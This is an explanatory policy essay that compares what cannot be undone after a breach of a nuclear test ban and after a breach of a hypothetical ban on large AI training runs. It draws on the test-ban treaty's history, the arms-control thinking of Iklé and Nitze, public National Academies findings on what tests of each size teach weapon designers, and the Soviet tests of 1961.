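# What cannot be undone after a prohibited nuclear test or AI training run

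## Detecting, punishing and undoing a breach

A ban on nuclear tests and a ban on training very large AI models both forbid an activity because of what it produces. A test explosion gives weapon designers measurements of how their device behaved, and a training run, the computation that produces an AI model from data, gives its developer a working model. Whether the world can recover from a detected nuclear test depends on what recovery means and on what the violator still has after the penalties. People who compare the two bans often assume that recovery is possible. They treat the test ban as more forgiving because sensors detect a test within hours and other governments then have months or years to react, whereas a forbidden AI model might do harm before anyone outside the project knew of it.

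"Breach" here means an act that a treaty, a binding resolution or a declared moratorium forbids. These differ a good deal in legal force, which matters for nuclear tests because the main treaty has never taken effect.

### The test ban in late 2026

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996. Article I, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), bars each member state from testing a nuclear weapon by exploding it and from setting off any other nuclear explosion. Each state must also prevent such explosions anywhere under its jurisdiction or control, and take no part in anyone else's. The treaty sets no yield (the energy an explosion releases, given in tons or kilotons of TNT) below which a test is lawful. *Text of the Treaty*, by the treaty's organisation in Vienna (CTBTO), explains that civilian explosions are not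 exempt. FAS's commentary, *Article I*, traces the language to the Limited Test Ban Treaty. That treaty has been in force since October 1963, but it covers only the atmosphere, outer space and the seas, and states went on testing underground.

The 1996 treaty takes effect 180 days after 44 named states have all ratified it, so any one of them can block it. These states took part in the 1996 negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. Thirty-five have ratified. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified (the US Senate refused its consent in October 1999). India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified and then revoked its ratification in 2023. Support elsewhere is close to universal, but ratifications by states outside the 44 do not bring the treaty closer to taking effect. Tonga's ratification in July 2026 brought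 the number of parties to 179, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, and the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* ("What the CTBT is") counts 188 signatures.

The treaty's monitoring network is already operating, with 307 of a planned 337 facilities certified as of September 2025. On-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force, as Robert Floyd, the organisation's head, explained in Kommersant's *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* (2026), an interview he gave while about 250 experts rehearsed an inspection in Namibia. The treaty's enforcement bodies must also wait. Once they exist, an Executive Council of 51 states could ask a violator to "redress the situation" within a set time. It is hard to say how a government could redress an explosion that has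 already happened, though it could close a tunnel or promise not to test again. The other parties could not expel it, because Article II protects every party's membership.

For most nuclear-armed states, the only barrier to an underground test is their own moratorium. The ratifying states conceded in their 2025 declaration that moratoria lack the permanent and binding effect of a treaty in force. North Korea is an exception because the Security Council has ordered it to abandon its nuclear weapons and programmes.

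North Korea also carried out the last known test, on 3 September 2017. In January 2026 the pause since that test became the longest of the nuclear age, Lendon reported for CNN in *Good news*. The record already looked fragile, because in October 2025 President Donald Trump had vowed to start testing "on an equal basis" with Russia and China, and on 5 November President Vladimir Putin had told the Russian military to prepare for tests. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that Trump had addressed his order to the Department of War, which does not test nuclear weapons, and that listeners could not tell whether he meant explosions or missile flights. A year later Washington had still not given a clear answer, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*.

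Trump has also accused Russia and China of carrying out tests, which both deny. American scientists recently set off conventional explosives in a large cavity about 300 metres under Nevada to learn what a muffled nuclear test looks like on a seismometer. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) links the experiment to the allegation that China tests in this way. It is therefore only safe to speak of the "last known test".

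### Training runs and weights

AI has no equivalent of the test ban, either in force or waiting to enter into force. Such a ban would apply to training runs, in which developers make a model. They start with a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. They feed it data, and their computers adjust the numbers repeatedly until the program's outputs improve. The final numbers are the weights, and together with the code to run them they make up the working model. Anyone who has both can use the model without repeating the training.

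Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Proposals for a ban usually set the limit at a number of FLOP or a level of measured ability. No treaty or binding resolution yet imposes either limit, and a prohibited training run remains hypothetical.

The size of a training run is easier to measure than the resulting model's ability, but it is an unreliable guide to that ability. As algorithmic efficiency improves, a given level of ability takes less computation, so a fixed limit in FLOP allows stronger models over time. Developers can also use distillation, in which they train a model on another model's outputs to give it some of that model's abilities.

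### Iklé's question

In his January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article "After Detection—What?", Fred Iklé asked what should happen once a violation is detected. Governments were then negotiating a test ban under an informal moratorium, which the Soviet Union ended that September. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, notes that Iklé was thinking almost exclusively of the proposed test ban. Iklé thought the debate over whether instruments could detect cheating neglected the more important question of what would follow. In his view, a government considering a violation weighs whether it will still gain after others react, and even a high chance of detection will not deter it if it expects to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

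He considered the possible reactions to a breach and had confidence in few of them. He thought people would forget a breach too quickly for world opinion to do much. In his view, political and economic sanctions work better on cautious governments than on adventurous ones, and they are hard to keep up because the injured state usually has longer-term business that matters more to it than a past evasion. He doubted that sanctions would be viable without military measures behind them.

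He divided the military measures into restorative and punitive ones. Iklé (1960), in the RAND memorandum *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, had already described restoration as putting the injured country where it would have stood without an agreement. Under a test ban, that means resuming tests. Iklé described the cheat's view of restoration as "heads you lose, tails we're even", and expected it to be a weak deterrent.

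Let G be the value of an undetected violation and p the chance of detection. If restoration cancels the gain every time monitors catch the violator, cheating is worth (1 − p)G on average, which is never below zero, however good the monitors are. If detection also brings a penalty P, the average becomes (1 − p)G − pP, and cheating loses on average only when P is greater than G(1 − p)/p. With a 90 per cent chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed one-ninth of G.

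Iklé therefore preferred punitive measures. He argued that a violation should change how the injured state sees the violator and lead that state to give up negotiated restraint and spend more on arms. The violator would then have to reckon with being worse off in the long run, whatever it gained at first. This response also requires what Iklé called a "double sacrifice" from the injured state, which must accept a larger defence budget and the risk of a faster arms race. Roberts reads him as pessimistic about whether governments would make this sacrifice.

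The penalty must be larger if part of the gain survives detection. If a caught violator keeps a share k of G after everyone has responded, the same algebra shows that the penalty must exceed kG + G(1 − p)/p. If the violator keeps half, and the chance of detection is again 90 per cent, the penalty must exceed 0.61G, more than five times the earlier figure. Better monitoring shrinks the second term towards zero but does not change the first. A government that improves only its sensors therefore still faces a violator who gains whatever it gets to keep.

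Forty years later, Roberts identified obstacles that Iklé had not foreseen. In a treaty with many members, a violation may threaten only a few, and the others have little reason to help enforce the treaty. He observed that East Asian governments had shown little interest in Iraq's violations, and Middle Eastern governments little in North Korea's. Disputes over evidence had also grown worse, partly because states that do not want to punish anyone find it convenient to dispute the American evidence instead. Iklé's question is still in use, however. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* applies it to four cases, from the Versailles settlement to North Korea.

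### Nitze's standard

American officials later made the ability to respond part of their definition of effective verification. In 1988 the diplomat Paul Nitze told senators that verification is effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit". He was testifying on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a class of missiles. *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, a 2008 Arms Control Association article, quotes his definition and applies it to nuclear tests. During the hearings on the START treaty, Secretary of State James Baker repeated the definition and added that monitors should be able to spot patterns of marginal violations that pose no immediate risk.

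Nitze's standard is designed to disregard small violations. *The Case for U.S. Ratification of the CTBT* (2009) also takes military significance as the baseline, so the monitoring system must reliably detect explosions that would upset the strategic balance.

The benefit of a breach is less clear for a nuclear test than for missiles. With missiles, the benefit is the missiles themselves, and a rival who learns of them early enough can prepare. A nuclear test produces measurements immediately and may lead to an improved weapon in the field much later. There may well be time to deny the tester the weapon, but no response to a detected test can deny it the measurements, because it has them before anyone detects the explosion.

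### Three senses of recovery

A breach can be "recoverable" in three senses. The first is *reversal*, where the violator's gain is removed, as when a state that has built forbidden missiles cuts them up while inspectors watch. The second is *offset*, where the violator keeps the gain but other states restore the balance, for instance by testing or arming too. The third is *timely response*, where others can act before the gain does harm. This is possible if D + R is less than H, where D is the time from the breach until monitors detect it, R is the time governments then need to act, and H is the time from the breach until the gain becomes harmful.

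A response can succeed in one sense and fail in another. Police who seize a gun after a shooting have achieved reversal, but too late to help the victim. A state that matches its rival's new warhead with one of its own has achieved offset, but the rival still has its warhead. Iklé's "restoration" is a form of offset, because the violator keeps what it learned and the injured state makes up the difference with its own tests. Nitze asks for a timely response that also denies the violator the benefit, and either reversal or offset might do that.

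Punishment alone does not undo a breach. Sanctions may discourage the next violation or leave the violator worse off overall, but they do not take away what it gained from the test or training run, or restore the balance between the parties.

### What each side means by "recoverable"

The idea that the world can recover from a test-ban breach appears mostly as an assumption behind comparisons of detection time. Writers on AI look to the history of the test ban for guidance. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), for example, draws warnings for AI from arms control and begins with the test-ban negotiations of 1963. One can piece together a serious case for assuming that recovery is possible from the literature on verification.

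Nuclear tests can be detected quickly. North Korea's first test, in October 2006, had a yield of only 0.6 kilotons, but 31 seismic stations recorded it. The US Geological Survey published a good estimate of its location five hours later, and instruments in northern Canada, more than 7,000 kilometres away, picked up radioactive traces. A National Academy of Sciences panel had concluded in 2002 that the monitoring network could reliably identify explosions in hard rock down to 0.1 kilotons across Europe, Asia, North Africa and North America.

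It is possible in principle to hide a test by digging a cavity big enough to muffle the shock. The cavity's radius in metres must be more than 25 times the cube root of the yield in kilotons, so a one-kiloton test needs a cavity more than 50 metres across. The Academy's panel judged that nobody could confidently hide more than one or two kilotons this way.

States also seem to learn less from small tests. A 1995 study by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, found that testing at 0.5 kilotons would bring only minimal gains towards a new design. A state that wants to change a design needs several tests, and each one is another chance to get caught. The Arms Control Association lists six things that a secret tester must get right, such as trapping the radioactive gases and keeping the yield no higher than planned. If the tester has a 90 per cent chance of getting each one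 right, the chance of hiding one test is 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent, and the chance of hiding three is about 15 per cent. This calculation assumes that the six tasks are independent, but a tester with good geology and long experience could do well on several of them at once. The estimate also comes from supporters of the treaty, but the monitoring network has grown since they made it, from 233 certified facilities in 2008 to more than 300.

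The overall argument is that monitors will probably catch any test large enough, or any series of tests long enough, to matter. The violator must then turn its results into weapon designs, and build and deploy the weapons. Its rivals can use that time to arm, test or form a coalition against it, so the strategic balance need never shift. This argument is reasonable, and it may well be right for a single test by a state with few weapons.

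The objection to this is that the tester keeps what it learned, since neither sanctions nor a rival's tests remove the measurements. Preventing states from gaining that knowledge is a large part of the ban's purpose. Its preamble presents an end to testing as a way of constraining "the development and qualitative improvement of nuclear weapons". When Trump's order raised the prospect of American tests, Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reported that experts agreed other countries would test in turn and get a chance to catch up on nuclear knowledge. They were discussing lawful competition among states outside any treaty in force, so their view does not settle what a lone violator would gain. It does suggest that specialists count the knowledge itself as a gain, even before anyone uses it to build a weapon.

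Much of this disagreement comes from the word "recoverable". People who call a test breach recoverable usually mean that other states can respond in time or offset the violator's gain, while those who object that the data cannot be taken back mean that the breach cannot be reversed. Both can be right about the same explosion. The remaining dispute is factual: how much a state learns from one test, and whether other states can make up the difference at a price they will pay.

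The same confusion can arise with AI. Whether a forbidden model might do harm before anyone reacts is a separate question from whether the training run can be undone. Model weights are at least a physical record, so someone who found every copy could erase them, which is impossible with a physicist's understanding of an explosion.

### A worked case

Suppose a treaty in force bans training runs above some limit, and a developer in a member state carries out a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, well over that limit. On 100,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the run takes 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days. It produces a model with one trillion weights, which take up two terabytes of storage at two bytes per weight. Inspectors discover the run only after it has finished.

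If inspectors had found the run in its second month, they could have shut it down before most of the computation was done. Instead they found it after it had finished, and they now face a trained model, in an unknown number of copies, and a staff who have learned how to carry out such a run. Once the news is out, developers everywhere will also know that the result can be achieved. The nearest nuclear counterpart is a single underground test that seismologists locate the same afternoon. There, too, the authorities find out only after the tester has its data.

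## What a nuclear test teaches the state that carries it out

Seismologists who detect an underground test can work out where it happened and roughly how large it was. The team that set it off learns far more, because it had instruments beside the device. The usefulness of those measurements depends mainly on the size of the explosion and how much testing the state had already done.

### From an explosion to a design code

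To test new weapons underground, American crews usually lowered the device and a canister of instruments down a deep shaft in Nevada. The instruments had to send out their readings before the explosion destroyed them. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's (2012) slides on its testing history, the resulting data included seismic readings, chemical analyses of the radioactive debris and the "reaction history", a record of how the nuclear reaction developed over time.

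Designers use these records to check and correct their design codes, the computer programs that predict how a weapon will behave. A code calculates how quantities such as temperature and pressure change throughout the device from one instant to the next. As the Los Alamos writer Brian Fishbine explained, a simulation gives far more diagnostic information than a test, because the program can calculate these quantities at any point. But the calculated values may be wrong, so designers run the code on a device they have already exploded and compare the prediction with the record. If the two differ, they look for the fault in the physics or the inputs, correct it and try again until the code reproduces what the instruments measured. They then use the corrected code on the next design.

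A code that reproduces every past test can still be wrong about a design unlike any of them. American laboratories therefore compare the margin, M, by which they expect a component to exceed the performance the weapon needs, with the uncertainty, U, which is how far off that prediction could be. They trust the design if M/U is comfortably above 1. Suppose a component should deliver 30 per cent more energy than the weapon requires and the prediction could be off by 20 per cent, giving a ratio of 1.5. If designers change the weapon so much that the prediction could be off by 40 per cent, the ratio falls to 0.75, and they can no longer be sure that the weapon will work. A new test would reduce U again. In a letter report on this method, the National Academies reviewed how the laboratories use their archive of old tests, for example to set baselines for codes and to inform the annual assessment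 of the stockpile.

A design is within the tested range if its margin still exceeds the uncertainty, meaning it is close enough to past tests for a government to trust it without a new one. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) wrote in an article about its current experiments that "minimizing extrapolation is critical." The National Academy of Sciences panel of 2002 had reached the same view. In its summary, published in the Arms Control Association's *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*, the panel expected that without testing the United States would add only nuclear designs with "a credible test pedigree" to its stockpile. Otherwise, it would have to accept much less confidence in the weapon or go back to simpler types.

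Designers needed measurements from tests because their predictions were sometimes wrong. *Tickling the Sleeping Dragon's Tail* (Frankel, Scouras and Ullrich, 2021), a Johns Hopkins study of whether the United States should test again, gives examples. The Castle Bravo test of 1954 released fifteen megatons, well above what its designers expected. A 1987 report to Congress identified fifteen weapon types whose faults in yield or safety were discovered only after deployment. Many of these dated from the rush around the 1958 moratorium, when the laboratories carried out ten tests in the five days before it began and then kept building weapons for three years without testing any. New designs typically took about ten tests each, and some of those tests failed.

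Many designers understandably objected when the United States gave up testing. The last American test, Divider, took place on 23 September 1992 and was the country's 1,054th (Grant 2021, *Bridging Divider*). Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos at the time, recalled in Discover's *Testing Nuclear Weapons is More Important Than Ever* that his designers were "extremely skeptical" that computer models could replace explosions. The 2002 panel judged that confidence in the existing stockpile had a better technical basis than it had when testing stopped.

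Old test measurements become more useful as the tools for analysing them improve. The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) notes that Americans designed much of their surviving stockpile on computers that performed about ten million operations per second. A personal computer in 2000 could perform a billion. Los Alamos still reanalyses its old test data, and designers still use codes from the testing era as reference points for newer ones, as Sandia National Laboratories' *Integrated Codes* describes.

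The data also have uses that nobody planned at the time of the tests. A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory has begun to extend codes tuned to existing weapons to explore new designs. According to another National Academies report, analysts need experience with underground test data to predict how a foreign weapon would perform. A state that broke a test ban today could expect its measurements to become more useful in the same way, as long as it kept the records and people who understood them.

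### What tests of each size can achieve

The fullest public account of what a state could learn from each size of explosion is a table in *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a National Research Council report on what a government could gain by cheating. The version below condenses that table. An experienced state can also do everything listed for an inexperienced one, and either can do at a higher yield whatever it could do at a lower one. The online text of the original gives the last row as less than 10 kilotons, but the surrounding chapter and the matching 2002 table show that it should be more than 10.

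| Yield | Chance of concealment | A state with little test experience could | An experienced state could also |
|---|---|---|---|
| No self-sustaining reaction | Lawful under the treaty | Study materials; develop simple, bulky fission weapons | Gain limited insight into boosted weapons |
| Under 1 ton | Likely to stay undetected | Gain experience with weapons physics | Carry out safety tests; validate some unboosted designs; settle some questions about its codes |
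| 1 to 100 tons | May escape detection, depending heavily on location | Carry out safety tests; pursue unboosted designs | Develop weapons with yields well below a kiloton |
| 100 tons to 1 kiloton | Likely to be detected unless the tester takes steps to hide it | Pursue improved designs; gain confidence in certain small ones | Prove compact weapons of up to 1 kiloton; validate some untested designs and some design codes |
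| 1 to 10 kilotons | Unlikely to be concealable | Begin work on low-yield boosted weapons and eventually test low-yield thermonuclear ones | Develop and fully test both |
| Over 10 kilotons | Not concealable | Eventually develop and fully test boosted and thermonuclear weapons | Fully test new configurations; pursue advanced strategic concepts |

An unboosted weapon uses only fission. A boosted one uses a little fusion to make the fission more efficient, and a thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, gets much of its power from a separate fusion stage. Safety tests check that a weapon will not produce a nuclear explosion if an accident sets off its chemical explosive.

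An experienced state learns more than a beginner from an explosion of the same size. Below one ton, a beginner mostly gets practice, while a state that has carried out hundreds of tests can settle a question about its design codes, because it already has codes worth correcting and earlier results to compare with the new one. The National Research Council concluded that established nuclear powers could use small hidden tests to partly validate their design codes and to modernise their arsenals. States with less experience could build confidence, or develop inefficient unboosted weapons that might threaten their region.

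The committee judged that Russia and China were unlikely to deploy new types of strategic weapon outside the range of their past tests without "several multi-kiloton tests". It thought other states would also need tests of several kilotons before they could trust modern two-stage hydrogen bombs. It expected that a completed monitoring network and well-funded American intelligence systems would together probably detect these explosions, even if the tester tried to hide them.

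In the 2002 Academies report, the panel put the practical limit for a hidden test at one or two kilotons. In the 2012 report, the committee thought that hiding a test was less and less credible above one kiloton, or above a few hundred tons at well-monitored sites. A state testing in secret could therefore learn less than before, but nothing in those years reduced what it could learn if it did not mind detection.

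The committee warned that any such table risks oversimplifying a complex technical subject. It also did not persuade everyone. In *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty: Questions and Challenges*, a Heritage Foundation paper, Robinson, Foster and Scheber (2012) wrote that technically expert defence specialists still disagreed. Much of the evidence about weapons is secret, so outsiders cannot check individual entries. The broad pattern is safer to rely on, because the 2002 panel, which used slightly different yield bands, also placed the full development of hydrogen bombs at yields too large to hide.

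### Why the most useful tests are the easiest to detect

The committee's formula for the seismic magnitude of an explosion makes it possible to put numbers on this pattern. For a test in hard rock, in a region that carries seismic waves well, the magnitude m depends on the yield Y in kilotons:

m = 4.45 + log₁₀ Y

An explosion of 90 tons (0.09 kilotons) has a magnitude of 3.4. The monitoring network's main seismic stations, as they stood in 2007, would detect an explosion of that size 90 per cent of the time across Asia, Europe and North Africa. They would detect an explosion of about 35 tons, which has a magnitude of 3.0, only 10 per cent of the time. A government that wants a 90 per cent chance of escaping detection must therefore keep its yield to little more than a third of 90 tons.

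A 10-kiloton explosion, large enough for a state to fully test some of the more advanced weapons, has a magnitude of 5.45 according to the formula. That is two magnitudes above the 90 per cent threshold, so the ground motion is about a hundred times stronger than the stations need. The committee intended the formula for explosions below a kiloton, so the exact figure is uncertain, but it would have to be too high by two magnitudes for the test to be hard to detect. In regions that carry seismic waves poorly, the constant in the formula falls from 4.45 to 4.05, but a 10-kiloton test still has a magnitude of about 5.

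Setting off a 10-kiloton explosion in a cavity would probably not hide it. The best muffling on record reduced the apparent yield by a factor of 70, in a 0.38-kiloton American test inside a salt deposit. The same reduction would make a 10-kiloton explosion look like one of about 143 tons, with a magnitude of 3.6, which the network would probably still detect. The committee thought a factor of 20 to 40 was more plausible in hard rock, where nobody has ever tried to muffle a nuclear explosion, and the apparent yield would then be 250 to 500 tons. Explosions above one kiloton have been muffled by factors of only 10 to 20.

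A government learns the most from the tests that are easiest to detect. The monitoring network can discourage a government that would test only in secret, and so it prevents some explosions. But if a government is willing to be caught, the network does not reduce what that government learns from the test.

The main counterargument is that one large test is seldom enough. A new design took the Americans about ten tests, and the committee thought that even Russia and China would need several. If other governments could stop the programme after the first explosion, the tester would keep the data from that test but get no more. Detection can therefore limit how much a state learns in total, but only if someone then acts on it effectively, which is why Iklé's question of what happens after detection matters here.

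Spreading the work over many small explosions would not help much, because the risk of discovery grows with each one. A tester with a 90 per cent chance of hiding each test would have only about a 35 per cent chance of hiding ten, if the chances are independent. Unless it could muffle the explosions, the tester would also have to keep each one to about 35 tons, which is too small for the work that leads to modern strategic weapons.

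### When a state needs one test, or none

A single explosion can still be worth a great deal if the tester has one question to answer. The 2012 committee gave two examples. An established nuclear power might want to confirm that it has fixed an important fault in a warhead. A new one might want to know that its first weapon works, as the United States did with the Trinity test in July 1945. In either case the government might accept the risk of discovery, since it would run that risk only once. (North Korea may have wanted others to notice its tests, in which case discovery was no deterrent.)

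A single test is most valuable when someone else has done the earlier work. The 2002 panel considered a state that receives a weapon design from abroad. Such a state does not know whether the plans are genuine or whether its own engineers have followed them correctly. One full-size test would settle both doubts. The state might learn little general physics, but it would have good reason to trust the other weapons it built to the same plans. The panel added that the explosion might be too large to hide. Even if the test were detected, the state would have its result before any response came.

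Some nuclear weapons need no nuclear test. Nobody had tested the type of bomb that destroyed Hiroshima before its use in August 1945. South Africa later built six weapons without a nuclear test and dismantled them when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The 2012 committee concluded that even a country with modest industry and no test experience could confidently build and deploy a simple fission weapon, if it could get enough fissile material. A test ban therefore does little to stop a state from getting a first, crude weapon. It mainly limits the state's later progress towards smaller, lighter and more powerful ones.

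An experienced state can also keep using much of what it learned from its past explosions, even under a test ban. The committee thought that Russia could almost certainly field new low-yield battlefield weapons based on old designs, without a new test. These weapons would be new in military terms, but a test ban would not prevent them because they would fall within the range already tested. A state could likewise keep using anything it learned from a prohibited test.

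### Experiments too small to detect

States can also learn something from nuclear reactions too small for outsiders to notice. In a hydronuclear experiment, scientists set off a weapon's chemical explosive around too little nuclear material for a normal nuclear explosion, so the reaction starts but releases very little energy. In practice, the United States limited this energy to the equivalent of 2 kilograms of high explosive, while Russia allowed up to 100 kilograms.

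The United States carried out 46 such experiments during the moratorium of 1958 to 1961. Los Alamos conducted 35 of them, and the Livermore laboratory conducted the other 11 in Nevada. After the moratorium began, scientists realised that some weapons already in production might give a nuclear yield if their chemical explosive went off by accident, and they could not use ordinary tests to find out. President Eisenhower ruled that the experiments were not nuclear weapon tests, so the US government did not consider them a breach of the moratorium. The State Department interprets the 1996 treaty as barring test explosions with any nuclear yield, which would rule out these experiments.

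The experiments released very little energy. The limit for each was the equivalent of one pound of explosive according to the 2012 report, or four pounds according to the 2002 report. The largest nuclear release was equivalent to less than a hundredth of a pound, or about five grams. The monitoring network detects a 90-ton explosion nine times out of ten, but an explosion of that size releases some 18 million times as much energy as the largest of these experiments did. The 2012 committee judged such experiments "essentially impossible to detect by any known remote techniques", and even inspectors at the site might struggle to tell them from lawful ones.

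The small experiments helped American scientists find and understand the fault. They confirmed that the safety problem was serious, and the government stopped production of the affected weapons. But Frankel and colleagues add that the laboratories could modify the stockpile with confidence only after full testing resumed in late 1961. Only the larger explosions of full tests showed that the corrected weapons would still work.

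Soviet scientists used the method more widely. A catalogue by Viktor Mikhailov, a former Russian minister of atomic energy, lists 85 hydronuclear experiments at the Semipalatinsk site in Kazakhstan between 1958 and 1989. Some of them measured how plutonium and uranium behave under extreme pressure and heat, the kind of data used in design codes. The 2012 committee accepted that such work could help Russia somewhat in maintaining or modernising its weapons, but thought Russia was unlikely to be able to use it to develop new strategic capabilities outside its past test experience.

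American laboratory directors told the committee that even if they could carry out hydronuclear experiments again, they would rather spend the money on computer modelling and other experiments. This is fairly strong evidence that a state with a large archive and modern facilities would gain little from hydronuclear experiments, since the directors had no obvious reason to play down a tool they wanted. It is weaker evidence about a state without such an archive, but the experiments are difficult for a beginner and use up scarce plutonium or enriched uranium. The committee could not identify any significant advantage that a state would gain from testing below one ton, so most of the explosions that monitors are sure to miss would change little.

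### France's last series

France is the clearest example of a state that stored up knowledge from tests for later use. It carried out its final series in the Pacific in 1995 and 1996, shortly before it signed the test ban treaty. The series was not a breach in the sense used here, because President Jacques Chirac had openly ended France's own moratorium before the first explosion and no treaty in force forbade France to test underground. But a state that did breach a ban would gain the same kind of knowledge.

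The French government knew that it would have to replace its warheads as they aged. In its 2008 defence White Paper, which the National Research Council quotes, it explained that without tests it could not guarantee to make identical copies. A small change in a material or production method might affect performance, and nobody could check the result with an explosion. France planned instead to base new warheads on a "robust warhead" concept, which it had validated during its final test series. Engineers would then design the weapons using fast computers and laboratory experiments.

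A robust design has a large margin M, so a moderate error in the engineers' predictions would not make the finished warhead fail. The tests showed that the general approach worked, and they extended the tested range to cover weapons that France had not yet built. The 2002 American panel similarly urged the laboratories to increase the performance margins of existing warheads through changes that need no nuclear test, as insurance against ageing and small differences in manufacture.

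The evidence for the French case comes from the French government, which has an interest in convincing others that its deterrent works. Nobody outside the programme can examine the data, and no explosion has shown that the new warhead performs as intended. But France based the future of its nuclear force on these results, and it could hardly have done so if its own weapon designers had not trusted them.

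The delay between testing and deployment was also long. The White Paper appeared twelve years after the last explosion, and the air-launched missile that would carry the first of the new warheads had still not been deployed. An opponent would have had those years to prepare a response. Over the same period France ratified the treaty and dismantled its Pacific test site, but its engineers kept using what they had learned there.

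## What states kept after they were caught testing

France's last tests broke no promise still in force. The Soviet Union did break one in the autumn of 1961, and American scientists then spent months working out what the Soviets had learned. This is the best-documented breach of a test moratorium because the US government has since released many of those scientists' assessments, though with long passages blacked out.

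### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

No treaty forbade nuclear tests in 1961. On 22 August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from the start of talks on a ban, as long as the Soviet Union did not resume its own. The talks opened in Geneva on 31 October. A week later Eisenhower complained in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) that the Soviet Union was still testing. It stopped soon afterwards, and as far as anyone knows the three negotiating countries, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, carried out no ordinary nuclear test until September 1961.

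Their promises were weaker than the word "moratorium" suggests. In 1959 Washington and London extended their suspensions to the end of the year, and the Soviet Union announced that it would not resume testing until another country did, Time reported. Two days before the American pledge ran out, Eisenhower (1959), in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, said that the United States considered itself "free to resume nuclear weapons testing" and promised only to announce any tests beforehand.

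Moscow's one possible excuse was that France, which took no part in the moratorium, had exploded its first bomb in February 1960. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, was unimpressed. In a February 1962 memorandum, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, he remarked that the French tests had not bothered the Soviets until they began to object on other grounds as well. It seems fair to call the Soviet tests a breach, but of a policy that Moscow had declared for itself.

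Two days before a conference of neutral countries opened in Belgrade, the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, so detection played little part. Other governments had missed the preparations. The United States Intelligence Board's *Brief of Special National Intelligence Estimate* (1961) put the Soviet decision in late July, after many months of work at the test sites. American analysts thought the most urgent technical motive was to develop missile defences.

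The Soviet Union also had more to gain from testing than the United States did, because it was behind and the moratorium helped preserve the American lead. In July 1961 the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing, a group of scientists under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, had advised Kennedy on whether to resume American tests. The panel expected the United States to keep some technological superiority for a while if neither side tested, but expected the two countries to reach about the same level of warhead technology fairly soon if both did. It did not consider any of the American tests then under discussion urgent.

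### What Soviet designers learned

The NSAM 205 Committee (1963), a group of US officials named after a presidential memorandum, counted 44 Soviet tests in about two months. Twenty-four had small yields, six were thermonuclear explosions of 100 to 1,000 kilotons, twelve released between 1 and 10 megatons, and two released more than 10 megatons. The largest released 58 megatons, nearly four times as much as Castle Bravo.

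The government asked the Foreign Weapons Evaluation Group to assess the series. This panel of weapons scientists was led by Hans Bethe, the Cornell physicist who had headed the wartime theoretical work at Los Alamos. It met three times and reported in January 1962. The panel worked largely from radioactive debris. It could use the debris to infer something about how each device was built, but not what Soviet instruments beside the device had recorded, so its conclusions describe the weapons better than what the Soviets learned from testing them.

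Several of the tests seem to have added little. Three explosions of 1.6 to 2.7 megatons looked like proof tests of devices from 1958, and a fourth closely resembled another 1958 test. At least two others showed "modest but significant improvements". Three more, of 2.9, 4.6 and 5.1 megatons, left debris very different from the rest, and the panel found them impressive, although the released text does not explain why. More than half of the small explosions that yielded debris showed signs of boosting, which gave Soviet designers a choice of boosted weapons. The panel concluded that the work between 1.5 and 5 megatons should have given them "very solid knowledge of the functioning of thermonuclear weapons".

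It also found limits to what the Soviets could do without more testing. It judged that they could probably make part of a certain improvement below one megaton with confidence and without a full-scale test, but were unlikely to risk all of it. They would need further tests to match American technology in the lightest weapons. After 44 explosions, some designs were still outside the tested range.

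In other accounts of the panel's work, the Soviet gain sounds larger. Notes in an archive of Marshall Islands nuclear documents kept by ICAAD, an advocacy group, quote a version of the study in which some Soviet weapons had no counterpart in American experience. In weight classes down to 1,000 pounds, Soviet weapons released as much energy per pound as American designers could expect at best from their own 1958 results. Time reported in February 1962 that the Soviet Union was catching up in many areas and had passed the United States in some.

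The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, had been calmer in December 1961. The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Council Statement on Test Ban* (1962) quotes a passage in which the Commission acknowledged that the Soviets had obtained "much useful information" but saw no reason to think that the balance of nuclear power had moved in their favour. The two judgements are compatible because a state can learn a great deal from tests before it has built anything with the results.

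Kennedy took much the same view. In *The President's News Conference* of 7 February, Kennedy (1962) described the United States as "amply strong for today and tomorrow", but he worried about the position three or four years later, once Soviet scientists had drawn lessons from their tests and extrapolated from them. Three weeks after the press conference, General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, warned the National Security Council (1962) that the Soviets might have made a major breakthrough. Kennedy doubted that the tests had given them a clear one.

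President Kennedy made his case to the public on 2 March, in an address the White House released as *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962). He said the Soviet tests had not in themselves given the Soviet Union superiority, but had provided its laboratories with "a mass of data and experience". He expected Soviet scientists to spend two or three years on analysis, experiment and extrapolation, and then to run another series of tests to confirm and extend their findings.

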